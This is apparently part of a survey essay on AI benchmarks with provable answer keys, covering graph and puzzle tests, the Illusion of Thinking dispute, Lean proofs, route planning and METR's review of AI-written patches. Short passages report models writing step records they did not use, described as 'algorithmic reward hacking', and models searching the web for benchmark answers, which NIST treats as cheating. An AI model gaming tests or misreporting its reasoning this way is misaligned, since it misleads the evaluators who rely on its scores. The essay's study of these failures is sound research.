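Most evaluators can't change how a model is trained, but they can grade its answers more finely, as Tang and colleagues did with GraphArena's four labels. They tested ten models from 2024, all now long out of date. On the larger versions of the NP-complete tasks, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found the optimum 7.2% of the time. About 45% of all its answers were valid but not the best possible, and 47% broke the rules of the problem, a difference that a right-or-wrong score would hide.

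Two models with almost the same score also failed in different ways. On these tasks, Gemma-7b was right 0.9% of the time and Qwen2.5-72b 0.7%. Gemma broke the rules in 69% of its answers. Qwen did so in 42%, but more than a third of its replies contained no answer the script could read.

The labels also help check a proposed improvement. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o write and run code for the same tasks, its accuracy rose from 6.3% to 7.9% and its share of rule-breaking, or "hallucinatory", answers fell from 43.6% to 35.4%. They conclude that writing code reduces hallucination, but some of the apparent gain may have come from programs that produced no answer instead of a wrong one. Missing answers rose from 3% to about 18%, while valid answers fell from 53.4% to 46.8%.

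GraphArena can't show why larger graphs are harder for models. A larger graph needs more calculation, but it also takes more text to describe, up to 6,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). A model might misread the graph before it calculates anything.

### Checking the steps

Kapoor, Kumar and colleagues, in *GraphStateEval* (2026), asked Gemma 3 12B to carry out Dijkstra's algorithm and two other graph algorithms and to write down the contents of each algorithm's memory after every step. A program computed the correct record for comparison. They tested only this model, with a single random seed on graphs of 3 to 12 points, and describe the results as exploratory.

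The number of points in a graph predicted its difficulty poorly. The model traced paths almost perfectly through graphs that formed a single line. On sparse random graphs it did worse beyond about six points, while on densely connected graphs it often did well up to about ten. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the better results on dense graphs to shallower searches.

The model also gave correct final answers more often than correct records. In the five-road network from the previous section, for example, Dijkstra's algorithm gives D a label of 9 after settling stop B. If a model writes 10, that step is wrong, but settling C still lowers D's label to 6, and the model still finds the shortest route. A model might also spot the answer directly in such a small graph, then write a record of steps it didn't use. Kapoor and colleagues call the gap "algorithmic reward hacking", which suggests the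 second explanation, but either one could produce the mismatch.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to ordinary reasoning text. They gave models 21 kinds of logic puzzle, extracted individual claims from the reasoning, such as "the cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9", and checked them with the puzzle software. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 both averaged 43.8% accuracy, but Kimi wrote over 50% more text. Correct solutions to the same puzzle by the same model could also differ greatly in how directly they reached the answer, with some including claims that were never used. Language models helped to extract the claims and decide which followed from which, so only part of this analysis rests on a provable key.

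### Checking each move

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, March 2026) uses checks on individual moves to help models while they work. The benchmark contains 300 puzzles of 20 kinds, including Sudoku, and a logic solver has confirmed that each has exactly one solution. In one version of the test, the model has to submit all its moves in a single reply. In the other, it works as an agent and can make a move, then run a check that shows any rule it has broken and where. Both versions score the model only on whether it solves the puzzle.

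Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning solved none of a set of 30 puzzles in a single reply and nine of them as an agent. On a set of 84, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting solved 20.2% in a single reply and 56.0% as an agent. A single-reply score would have badly underestimated both models. Besides error messages, the agent version gave the models many more turns and a chance to notice they had misunderstood the coordinates, so the messages can't be credited with all of the gain. An agent that could make moves one by one without those messages would be a useful comparison.

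The check can miss a mistake when it is made. If a Sudoku solver writes a 5 where the solution has a 7, and no other 5 is yet in the same row, column or block, the move breaks no rule. The mistake shows up only later, perhaps after many more moves.

Waugh also separated wrong answers from requests that returned nothing. When GPT-5.2 had to answer in a single reply at its highest setting, it solved 27% of the 300 puzzles, but 35% of its requests failed, apparently because the server cut them off after two to three hours. About 42% of the replies that arrived were right, which probably overstates the model's ability because harder puzzles are more likely to time out. Similar errors affected the agents. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning gained only 4.8 points from working as an agent, but half of its runs on the original 30 puzzles ended in such errors, so the small gain may reflect server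 problems as much as the model's ability.

Each result comes from a single run. There are 15 puzzles of each kind, so solving one more raises the score for that kind by 6.7 points.

### Scores in late 2026

Models have improved greatly since GraphArena, whose large graphs had at most 50 points. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) reports that accuracy fell below 50% only when graphs had more than 120 points. It attributes the drop to errors in carrying out the steps, weak memory, and long self-checking that did not improve the answers.

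ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like test worlds in which an agent has to discover the rules and the goal for itself. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. For the lower score, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. For the higher one, the software around it preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The higher score also came from a lower reasoning setting, so the software wasn't the only difference between the two tests. Still, someone who saw only the lower score could have concluded that the model was incapable of more than a third of the test.

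High scores can also hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Unlike the other tests in this section, this one has no computed key. People wrote the reference answers or criteria, and a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the replies against them. Another model reviewed only the replies marked wrong and flagged about 3% of them as possibly correct.

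Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that it would be right on all of four attempts at all four questions in a family, or 16 answers in a row. If *c* of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The score for a family is the product of these values for its four questions. Suppose a model makes one mistake in the 24 answers for a family. Its ordinary accuracy is 23/24, or 96%, but its family score is only C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%.

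| Model (November 2026) | Right on a single try | Right on four tries at one question | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Much of this drop is expected when a model must answer all four variants correctly. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures were unrelated across the four variants, its family score would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, which is close to the actual 80.5%. The variants were about as hard as the originals, and a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail others in the same family. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

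Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the scores also do not estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The scores do not show that people are more consistent than models either, because the human volunteers answered each original question only once and did not attempt the variants. The volunteers' accuracy was 90.8%, which several models beat on a single try.

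### Finding causes

To show that something causes a failure, a researcher has to change it while keeping everything else the same. Kelly and colleagues did this with reasoning effort. When they lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's setting from high to low, its score on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on visual tasks fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. For this model, too little reasoning can cause failures on mathematical and rule-following tasks but explains few of the failures on visual tasks. An analysis of the wrong answers by all 18 models supports this, attributing 73% of them to misperceived images.

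The experiments on shortest paths also changed the training. They show that, in these small models, a lack of slightly longer training examples causes much of the failure on long routes, and that neither reinforcement learning nor repeated attempts makes up for it. Tong and colleagues did not let the models reason at length before answering or write a program that runs Dijkstra's algorithm, both of which a large commercial model can do.

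They tested one of their findings on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, using mathematics problems written in ordinary language. With about 1,000 training examples, its accuracy on problems about gains rose from 70% to 82% when the examples covered as many combinations of operations as possible, but only to 72% when they gave ten solutions each to fewer problems. Covering more combinations also worked better for physics and probability problems. These results support their advice to prefer more questions over more solutions. They ran no comparable test with longer mathematics problems, so their evidence for recursive instability comes entirely from the grid maps.

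## Judgement that remains when the answer key is provable

A provable key settles whether an answer meets the task statement. People still write that statement, choose how a program reads the replies, and decide what the score means. They can make mistakes in any of these steps even when every grade is correct.

### Choices that the proof leaves open

Suppose an evaluator wants to test route planning and uses Dijkstra's algorithm to compute the key. They still have six choices to make.

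| Choice | Example in a test of route planning |
|---|---|
| Task | One shortest route, or a whole day of deliveries |
| Instance generator | Random networks or real street maps, and how large |
| Wording | A list of roads, a picture or a story |
| Answer parser (the program that finds the answer in a reply) | Whether "A, then C, then B" counts as A–C–B |
| Scoring rule | Full, partial or no credit for a route that is 2% too long |
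| Budget | How long the model may reason, and whether it may run code |

Graph theory doesn't settle any of these, and they can change the scores a lot. *A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. In each of its 1,054 tasks, a model gets some inputs and outputs of a hidden rule, such as rotating a grid, and must produce the output for a new input.

Four language models wrote the rules, and how they wrote them affected the results. The tested models did worse on flat grids than on three-dimensional cubes. Ma and colleagues trace the difference to the rule writers, rather than to three dimensions being easier for the models. Most of the gap came from rules written by o4-mini. Its rules for flat grids had conditions nested 2.33 deep on average, compared with 1.40 for cubes, so the flat tasks were harder.

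On 108 of the tasks, GPT-5 got 38% right and the newer GPT-5.4 only 23%, but GPT-5.4 used less than a third as many tokens. Ma and colleagues think that the reasoning budget and how the models approached the tasks explain the gap in scores better than a difference in ability does.

Answer formats cause a similar problem. When Ma and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on their puzzles, its score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 16% to 34%. The share of its replies in the required format also rose, from 14% to almost 100%. Some of the gain may therefore come from questions the model could already answer but had not answered in the required format.

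### Two models and two scoring rules

The scoring rule alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose models X and Y attempt the same ten routes. X finds the optimum six times and gives an invalid route four times. Y finds the optimum four times, and its other six routes are valid and within 5% of the optimum.

| Scoring rule | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Only the optimum passes | 60% | 40% |
| Any valid route within 5% of the optimum passes | 60% | 100% |

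Both rows are correct, and anyone can recompute them. More generally, suppose a near-optimal route earns *c* points, where *c* is between 0 and 1. X then has 6 points and Y has 4 + 6*c*, so Y leads whenever *c* is greater than 1/3. Someone has to choose the value of *c*, because it can't be computed with Dijkstra's algorithm.

The answer depends on what the routes are for. A courier firm would hardly notice an extra 5% but would lose a delivery each time a route included a road that doesn't exist, so it should prefer Y. A mathematician who needs exact optima and can discard invalid routes with a checker should prefer X.

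### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a study that had most of the advantages of a provable key. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They used four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
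- In Checker Jumping, red and blue counters on a line have to swap sides.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

A simulator checked every move, and a reply passed if its moves were legal and reached the goal, even if a shorter solution existed. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. Around that point they began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of their token budget left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities and may face fundamental barriers.

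*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, found that the River Crossing tests had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Every possible answer failed, including a correct statement that the puzzle was impossible. The simulator was right to reject each list of moves, but the task itself was flawed. A short program could have caught the mistake, because with six pairs, each of the twelve people and the boat is on one of two banks, which gives at most 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements to search.

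Lawsen also objected that the models had run out of tokens. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens a move, the list alone needs some 330,000 tokens, about five times the limit of 64,000. But accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, where the solution has 255 moves and needs only about 2,550 tokens. In an early version of the reply, Lawsen had estimated that models would run out of tokens with far fewer disks, assuming that they rewrite the whole list at every step. After readers objected, Lawsen corrected this and argued instead that the models choose to stop early, citing a replication in which a model wrote that it would cut the list short.

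Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. Nearly all the answers were correct, though he admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues respond that such programs are well known and probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. Both sides could accept every grade in both experiments and still disagree about how much writing such a program shows about reasoning.

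In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the towers of more than 12 disks and the crossings with six or more pairs. They explain the second change by saying that the puzzle changes when it needs a boat for four, which understates the problem, because those crossings had no solution. Their better defence is the position of the first mistake. With eight disks, it typically came around move 40 of 255, long before length could be a problem. Most models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

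In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the two disputed puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still failed at about eight disks, so the length of the reply can't fully explain the failure. The model did much better on solvable River Crossing puzzles, succeeding with 100 pairs and a boat that held four.

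That is less impressive than it sounds, because with a boat for four, every actor can stay with their own agent throughout. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings. The hardest puzzle was much smaller, with five pairs and a boat for three. Gemini also had little trouble with boats for two, the size Shojaee and colleagues used for three pairs, so the early failures they stress seem specific to particular models.

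A sudden collapse doesn't need a sudden change in how a model works. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that small errors build up over a long repetitive task until they push the model to a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: *r*, a rate of noise, and *q*, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

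accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)),

where *c* is the length of the task. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100, 22% at length 200 and 6% at length 400. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi, so just three more disks would take a model from near-perfect to near-hopeless, with the same small error rate all along. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case.

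The evidence still supports a fairly narrow version of the original claim, that several reasoning models of 2025 became unreliable at around eight disks when they had to write out every move without tools. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later used only the Tower of Hanoi, with at most eight disks, because the puzzle always has a solution and small towers avoid most of the argument about token limits. By November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) had reported a system built from language models that solved the puzzle with twenty disks, which takes just over a million moves. This result makes it hard to read the collapse as a fundamental limit on systems that use language models, but it doesn't show that one model could do the same in a single reply.

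### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Mathematicians who use Lean face a problem similar to the one with River Crossing, because the formal statement that Lean checks may not match the intended question.

In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved one version of Problem 124 from a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's open questions. Lean accepted the proof. Nguyễn's forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) records how mathematicians reacted. Thomas Bloom, who had posted the problem on the website, confirmed that the proof was correct but explained that Erdős had asked the question in two forms. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which came from two 1997 problem collections. Its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one, which came from a 1996 paper.

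Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who attributes this to a condition that Erdős left out. Without that condition, the problem follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. The translation into Lean seems to have been faithful to the website. The gap was between what Erdős wrote and what he probably meant, so comparing the Lean code with the published wording wouldn't have revealed it. Bloom also warned against reading much into the fact that the problem had been open for almost thirty years, since he doubted that anyone had seriously tried to solve it. He put its difficulty at the level of a mathematics competition.

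The same question came up on a larger scale after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in October 2026. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), an essay on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, argues that Lean code is valuable evidence, but that people need to test it first if an AI wrote it. Nobody had yet run such tests systematically for OpenAI's papers.

According to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes from the essay, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, a lesser result. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers. A reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem of every paper with code would have been wrong about 13%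 of the time.

Evaluators may still have good reasons to prefer formal proofs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs mathematics benchmarks, considered problems where the answer is an object that a program can check, such as a graph. It found that such checks can still pass wrong answers and fail right ones, and that most open problems require a general proof. Its benchmark of open conjectures therefore states each one in Lean, and a model must prove either the statement or its negation. A missing condition could make either one much too easy to prove, so people who know the subject have to read the statements carefully.

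### A judge inside a "formally verifiable" benchmark

A2RBench calls its tasks formally verifiable, and part of each task can be formally verified. A language model writes the hidden rule as a program *f* and writes a second program *g* that should undo it. The benchmark checks that *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *x* for every input *x* in the task. Ma and colleagues prove that if a rule passes this check for all possible inputs, it never turns two different inputs into the same output. They conclude that each task has a unique solution.

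This is true for someone who knows the rule, but the tested model sees only examples. Suppose a task shows that 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 4, and the model has to work out what 3 becomes. The answer is 6 if the rule is "double the number" and 8 if it is "raise 2 to the power of the number". Halving undoes the first rule and taking a logarithm undoes the second, so both rules pass the check. Ma and colleagues recognise that several rules can fit the same examples and appeal to the simplest one, but no program can measure simplicity in the sense they use.

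Another language model, GPT-5-Mini, therefore judges whether the examples are sufficient to work out the rule. It also judges whether a proposed rule makes sense and whether a puzzle is interesting enough to keep, and it marks the final answers, although the benchmark has already computed the correct ones. GPT-5-Mini also wrote some of the rules and came third of the 14 models tested, with a score of 36.9%.

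Ma and colleagues report a comparison between GPT-5-Mini and human judgement only for classifying how models reached their answers, not for approving puzzles or marking answers. A computer science student independently labelled 180 replies and agreed with GPT-5-Mini on 84% of the correct ones and 83% of the incorrect ones. Marking against a known answer is much easier than this classification, so it probably has fewer errors, but "formally verifiable" describes the programs that produce the key rather than every step that leads to a score.

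### Generators that favour some methods

Statisticians who study cause and effect have long used artificial answer keys. They want to know, for example, how much a drug improved a patient's health, but they can never see the same patient at the same moment both with and without the drug. To compare methods of estimating the effect, they often use simulated patients, for whom they know the true effect exactly because they wrote the simulation.

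Suppose a drug adds 3 points to a health score that otherwise depends on weekly exercise. Untreated patients score 2 with one hour of exercise and 4 with two hours. The only treated patient exercises for three hours. One method draws a straight line through the untreated patients' scores and predicts that the treated patient would have scored 6 without the drug. Another predicts 4, the score of the most similar untreated patient.

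| Simulation | True score without the drug at three hours | Score with the drug | Effect by straight line | Effect by nearest patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health keeps rising with exercise | 6 | 9 | 9 − 6 = 3 | 9 − 4 = 5 |
| Health levels off after two hours | 4 | 7 | 7 − 6 = 1 | 7 − 4 = 3 |

The true effect is 3 in both simulations, so the answer key is certain. But the straight-line method does better when the simulated data follow a straight line, and the nearest-patient method does better when they level off. A researcher who ran only one simulation would rank the methods correctly for that simulation but wouldn't know which one suits real patients.

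Instance generators for AI benchmarks can have the same effect. "Always head towards the destination" is an excellent rule on a map that is a complete grid, but it often fails in a city with a river and two bridges. A model that relies on this rule will do well if the evaluator generates complete grids, and the evaluator won't be able to tell why from the score.

A2RBench shows no clear sign that language models write tasks that favour models from the same company. On the tasks that GPT-5-Mini wrote, GPT-5-Mini averaged about 40%, while Gemini 3 Pro, from a different company, averaged about 48%. This is only one comparison, but an evaluator can easily repeat it by breaking down the scores by task writer.

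### Solutions the evaluator did not intend

A model can also get a right answer in a way that defeats the purpose of the test, and checking answers against a provable key won't reveal this. NIST discussed the problem as a form of cheating in late 2025, giving the example of Scale AI, a company that tests models. Scale AI caught some models using web search to look up benchmark answers. When it blocked a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

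For measurement purposes, NIST counts a solution as cheating if it goes against the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. Such a result may lack external validity, meaning it may not hold outside the test. It can also make comparisons unfair, since a model that does the task as intended may score lower than one that finds a loophole.

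This definition makes the evaluator's purpose part of the test. If an agent solves a route puzzle by writing Dijkstra's algorithm and running it, a company that wants good routes should be satisfied. Shojaee and colleagues, who wanted to know how well models reason through a puzzle, ruled out such tools. The same reply can succeed in one test and exploit a loophole in another, so evaluators need to say beforehand which kinds of help they allow.

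### From a score to an ability

Even if nobody cheats, someone has to decide what a score of 60% on route puzzles is evidence of. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat construct validity as the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the concept for things like personality, which nobody can observe directly.

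With a team of 29 experts, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About 81% used exact matching for at least some of their scores. Far fewer paid the same attention to what the scores meant:

- 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
- 53% offered evidence of construct validity.
- 39% chose at least some of their tasks because they were readily available.
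- 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These figures also depend on judgement. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The broad pattern is probably reliable, but a difference of a few percentage points is not.

Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics exam for American school students, to show how a test with a perfect key can mislead. The exam doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle the same problems with larger numbers. They recommend defining the ability first, sampling tasks that represent it, and testing separately for skills that the benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure, such as following a strict answer format.

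In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts of what makes a test valid. The causal account requires that the ability exist inside the model and cause the scores, which Freiesleben thinks is too hard to show for something as broad as reasoning. The inferential account requires that the evidence support the way people interpret and use the scores, but he objects that this explains too little of what reasoning is.

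He prefers the account that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, which defines an ability by its place in a "nomological network", a set of testable relations to other abilities and to observable behaviour. Researchers should write down the network before they build the benchmark, then check whether the scores fit it. If route puzzles measure planning, for example, models that do well on them should also do well on planning tasks in very different formats, and changing the names of the stops should not affect their scores.

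Benchmarks can fail tests like these, as when Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same format sometimes agree more closely than benchmarks with the same label. A2RBench provides another example. Ma and colleagues replaced the symbols in some of its puzzles, writing "a" for "0" and so on, but kept the rules the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy hardly changed, from 34.2% to 32.5%, but GPT-5's fell from 41.3% to 23.6%. Much of GPT-5's lead on the original puzzles therefore depends on familiar symbols, so the original scores are a poor measure of how well it finds abstract rules.

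The hard part is choosing the network. Freiesleben suggests starting from a well-tested theory of human abilities, partly because people will understand "reasoning" in the human sense anyway. He accepts that abilities may be related to one another differently in language models. If a prediction fails, it may then be unclear whether the benchmark is bad or the theory doesn't apply. But language models are unusually good subjects for this research, since a researcher can give the same model hundreds of tests without tiring it.

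### In defence of fixed choices

Scoring against a provable key still involves less judgement than asking a judge to rate replies. An evaluator chooses the task, the parser and the scoring rule once, can publish them, and applies them to every model, whereas a judge makes a new decision about each reply and can be stricter with one model than another without anyone noticing.

Public choices are also easier to correct. Outsiders could prove that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution because Shojaee and colleagues had stated the rules and the size of the boat exactly. A corrected version and a replication appeared within months.

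Flawed benchmarks can also be useful. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In 2012 a neural network easily beat its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, and set off rapid progress. A contest can identify a better method without measuring a general ability such as vision. The same article describes a 1987 speech benchmark whose poor results contributed to 25 years of little interest in, or funding for, AI research, so what people conclude from the scores also matters.

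The weak point in this defence is that identical rules don't necessarily treat models equally. A strict format lowers scores most for the models that are worst at following formats, and a small token budget lowers them most for those that reason at length. Publishing the models' replies along with the rules helps, because anyone who has the twenty routes from X and Y can rescore them under another rule in a few minutes. They can't do that if the evaluator publishes only two percentages.

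## Why real products lack a complete answer key

An answer key is provable only if the task statement settles which answers are correct. People who use a product rarely write such a statement. They type a destination or describe a bug and leave out most of what would make them happy with the result. Car navigation is a good example of how a provable key is lost, because a navigation app works on the same kind of graph as the route puzzles. A computer can prove something at every stage, but what it proves gets further from what the driver wants.

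### From road lengths to travel times

The task specified the length of every road in the five-road network, so four labels were enough to prove that no route could be shorter than 6. The same kind of proof works for a city with a million roads, provided that the map is right and the driver cares only about distance.

Most drivers care about time, but nobody knows at departure how long each road will take, so the app has to forecast it from current and past speeds. Dijkstra's algorithm can still find the fastest route according to the forecast. If the forecast varies during the journey, the algorithm needs only a small change, as long as entering a road later never gets a car to the end of it sooner. But the proof that the route is fastest now depends on the forecast being right. If a lorry breaks down on the recommended road, the trip may take 40 minutes, even though the route was the correct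 choice under a forecast of 20.

A more careful forecast gives several possible times for each route. Suppose the motorway is quick on eight days out of ten and jammed on the other two, while the back roads always take the same time.

| Route | Normal day (80%) | Bad day (20%) | Average | Chance of taking over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 18 minutes | 40 minutes | 22.4 minutes | 20% |
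| Back roads | 24 minutes | 24 minutes | 24 minutes | 0% |

A commuter with flexible hours should take the motorway, which saves 1.6 minutes on average. Someone whose train leaves in half an hour should take the back roads. Each answer is provable once the driver states their aim, but the driver gives the app only a destination.

The app's advice can also make its forecast wrong. If it sends thousands of cars down the back roads, that route will no longer take 24 minutes. In the puzzle, the roads stay the same length whatever the model answers.

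### What drivers want besides speed

Drivers also care about safety, simple directions and somewhere to park. A developer can put such wishes into a formula, for example

cost = minutes + λ × turns,

where λ is the number of extra minutes a driver would accept to avoid one turn. Suppose one route takes 20 minutes and has 11 turns, and another takes 24 minutes and has 3. The simpler route costs less if 24 + 3λ < 20 + 11λ, which means that λ must be greater than 0.5. For any given λ, a computer can prove which route through the city has the lowest cost. It can't prove that λ should be 0.6 rather than 0.4. That depends on the driver, and the same driver may want a different value at night or in a hired van.

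The developer can add terms for accidents and for time spent finding parking, but each term needs its own weight, and the list has no obvious end. A parent with a child asleep in the back may want to avoid a noisy road. Many drivers couldn't list everything they care about, because they only find out that they hate a certain junction when they reach it.

### Learning from the routes people take

Developers who can't get a full statement of what drivers want can study what drivers do. In *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, Shanjiang Zhu and David Levinson (2015) tested a common assumption in transport planning, that each driver takes the quickest route available. GPS records of journeys that residents of Minneapolis–St. Paul made over 8 to 13 weeks showed that most people did not take the quickest route. Standard programs for listing the routes a driver might consider also missed most of the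 routes people took, so a multiple-choice test built with such a program would often leave out the route the driver took.

A GPS record doesn't show why a driver chose a route, though. Some drivers may take a longer route because it is easier, and others because they don't know about the shorter one. An answer key that accepts only the shortest route would be wrong for the first group, and one that accepts only the usual route would be wrong for the second, who would probably be glad to learn of the shorter one.

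In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, which used drivers' choices as the answer key. Teams received thousands of real delivery routes and had to predict the order in which experienced drivers would visit a new set of stops. Amazon scored each answer by how much it differed from the driver's own sequence, with 0 for an exact match. It didn't reward the shortest trip, as in the similar travelling salesman problem, because experienced drivers know things that the planning software doesn't, such as where a van can stop, and Amazon wanted programs that captured this knowledge.

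The winners, William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun, specialise in the travelling salesman problem. As well as looking for short trips, they searched the drivers' records for patterns, such as finishing one delivery zone before starting the next, and made their route-finding program follow those patterns. Anyone can recompute a score in this contest and get the same number, but the answer key records what drivers did, and nobody has proved that their routes were the best. A program that found a better order than the driver would lose points for it. Amazon rated the quality of the historical routes, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

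In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes, Abueg and colleagues at Google inferred the weights themselves, by finding a penalty for each stretch of road that would explain the journeys people had made. In the small example above, a driver who keeps choosing the route with 3 turns must have a λ greater than 0.5, if time and turns are all that matter. If that route also ends beside a car park, the choice reveals much less, because the driver might choose it for the parking even with a λ of zero.

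Their system had 360 million adjustable numbers. Its suggested route exactly matched the one driven 16% to 24% more often than the existing method's did. In one case in Nottingham, the old system sent drivers on a detour because the map showed a gate across a private road. The gate was almost never shut, so drivers used the road anyway, and the new system learned to recommend it.

That is a real improvement, and work on the shortest-path algorithm could not have produced it. But exact matches with drivers' journeys are still an imperfect measure of route quality, because a high match rate may partly reflect drivers following the app's suggestions.

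### Software tests as a partial key

Many software projects come with automatic tests, which SWE-bench and similar benchmarks reuse to grade AI-written patches (proposed changes to a project's code). But the project's maintainers decide whether to merge a patch, and they consider more than whether it passes the tests.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards in August 2025. For its *Research Update*, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken 20 minutes to four hours on each task, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent couldn't see the tests the developers had written for their own solutions, and METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

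In one task, an agent had to write a function that cuts a section out of a text, counting characters as a reader sees them. A family emoji, for example, is stored as several characters but must count as one. The developer's 26 test cases covered such details well, but they didn't check whether the agent had explained the function to other programmers or written tests for it.

The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Eleven of the 15 had failed the tests, so the evidence that a patch can pass and still not be ready to merge comes from the other four. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. One didn't implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26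 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took.

Four patches is a small sample. If half of all patches that pass the tests were good enough to merge, a random sample of four would contain no mergeable patches about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Both projects are also large and unusually strict, and METR's staff had to guess what the maintainers would have said.

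In March 2026 METR published a larger study that relied on maintainers' judgment instead of guesswork. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had checked for faulty tasks. They reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 written by human programmers, without knowing which were which. The projects had merged all 47 of the human patches months or years earlier, but this time the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

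METR used this figure to adjust for inconsistency between reviews. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 0.34/0.68, or 50%. The adjustment reduced the gap between the maintainers' scores and the higher scores from the automatic tests from about 35 percentage points to about 24. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They rejected some patches for style, but others failed to fix the reported bug or broke something else, and the tests had missed these errors.

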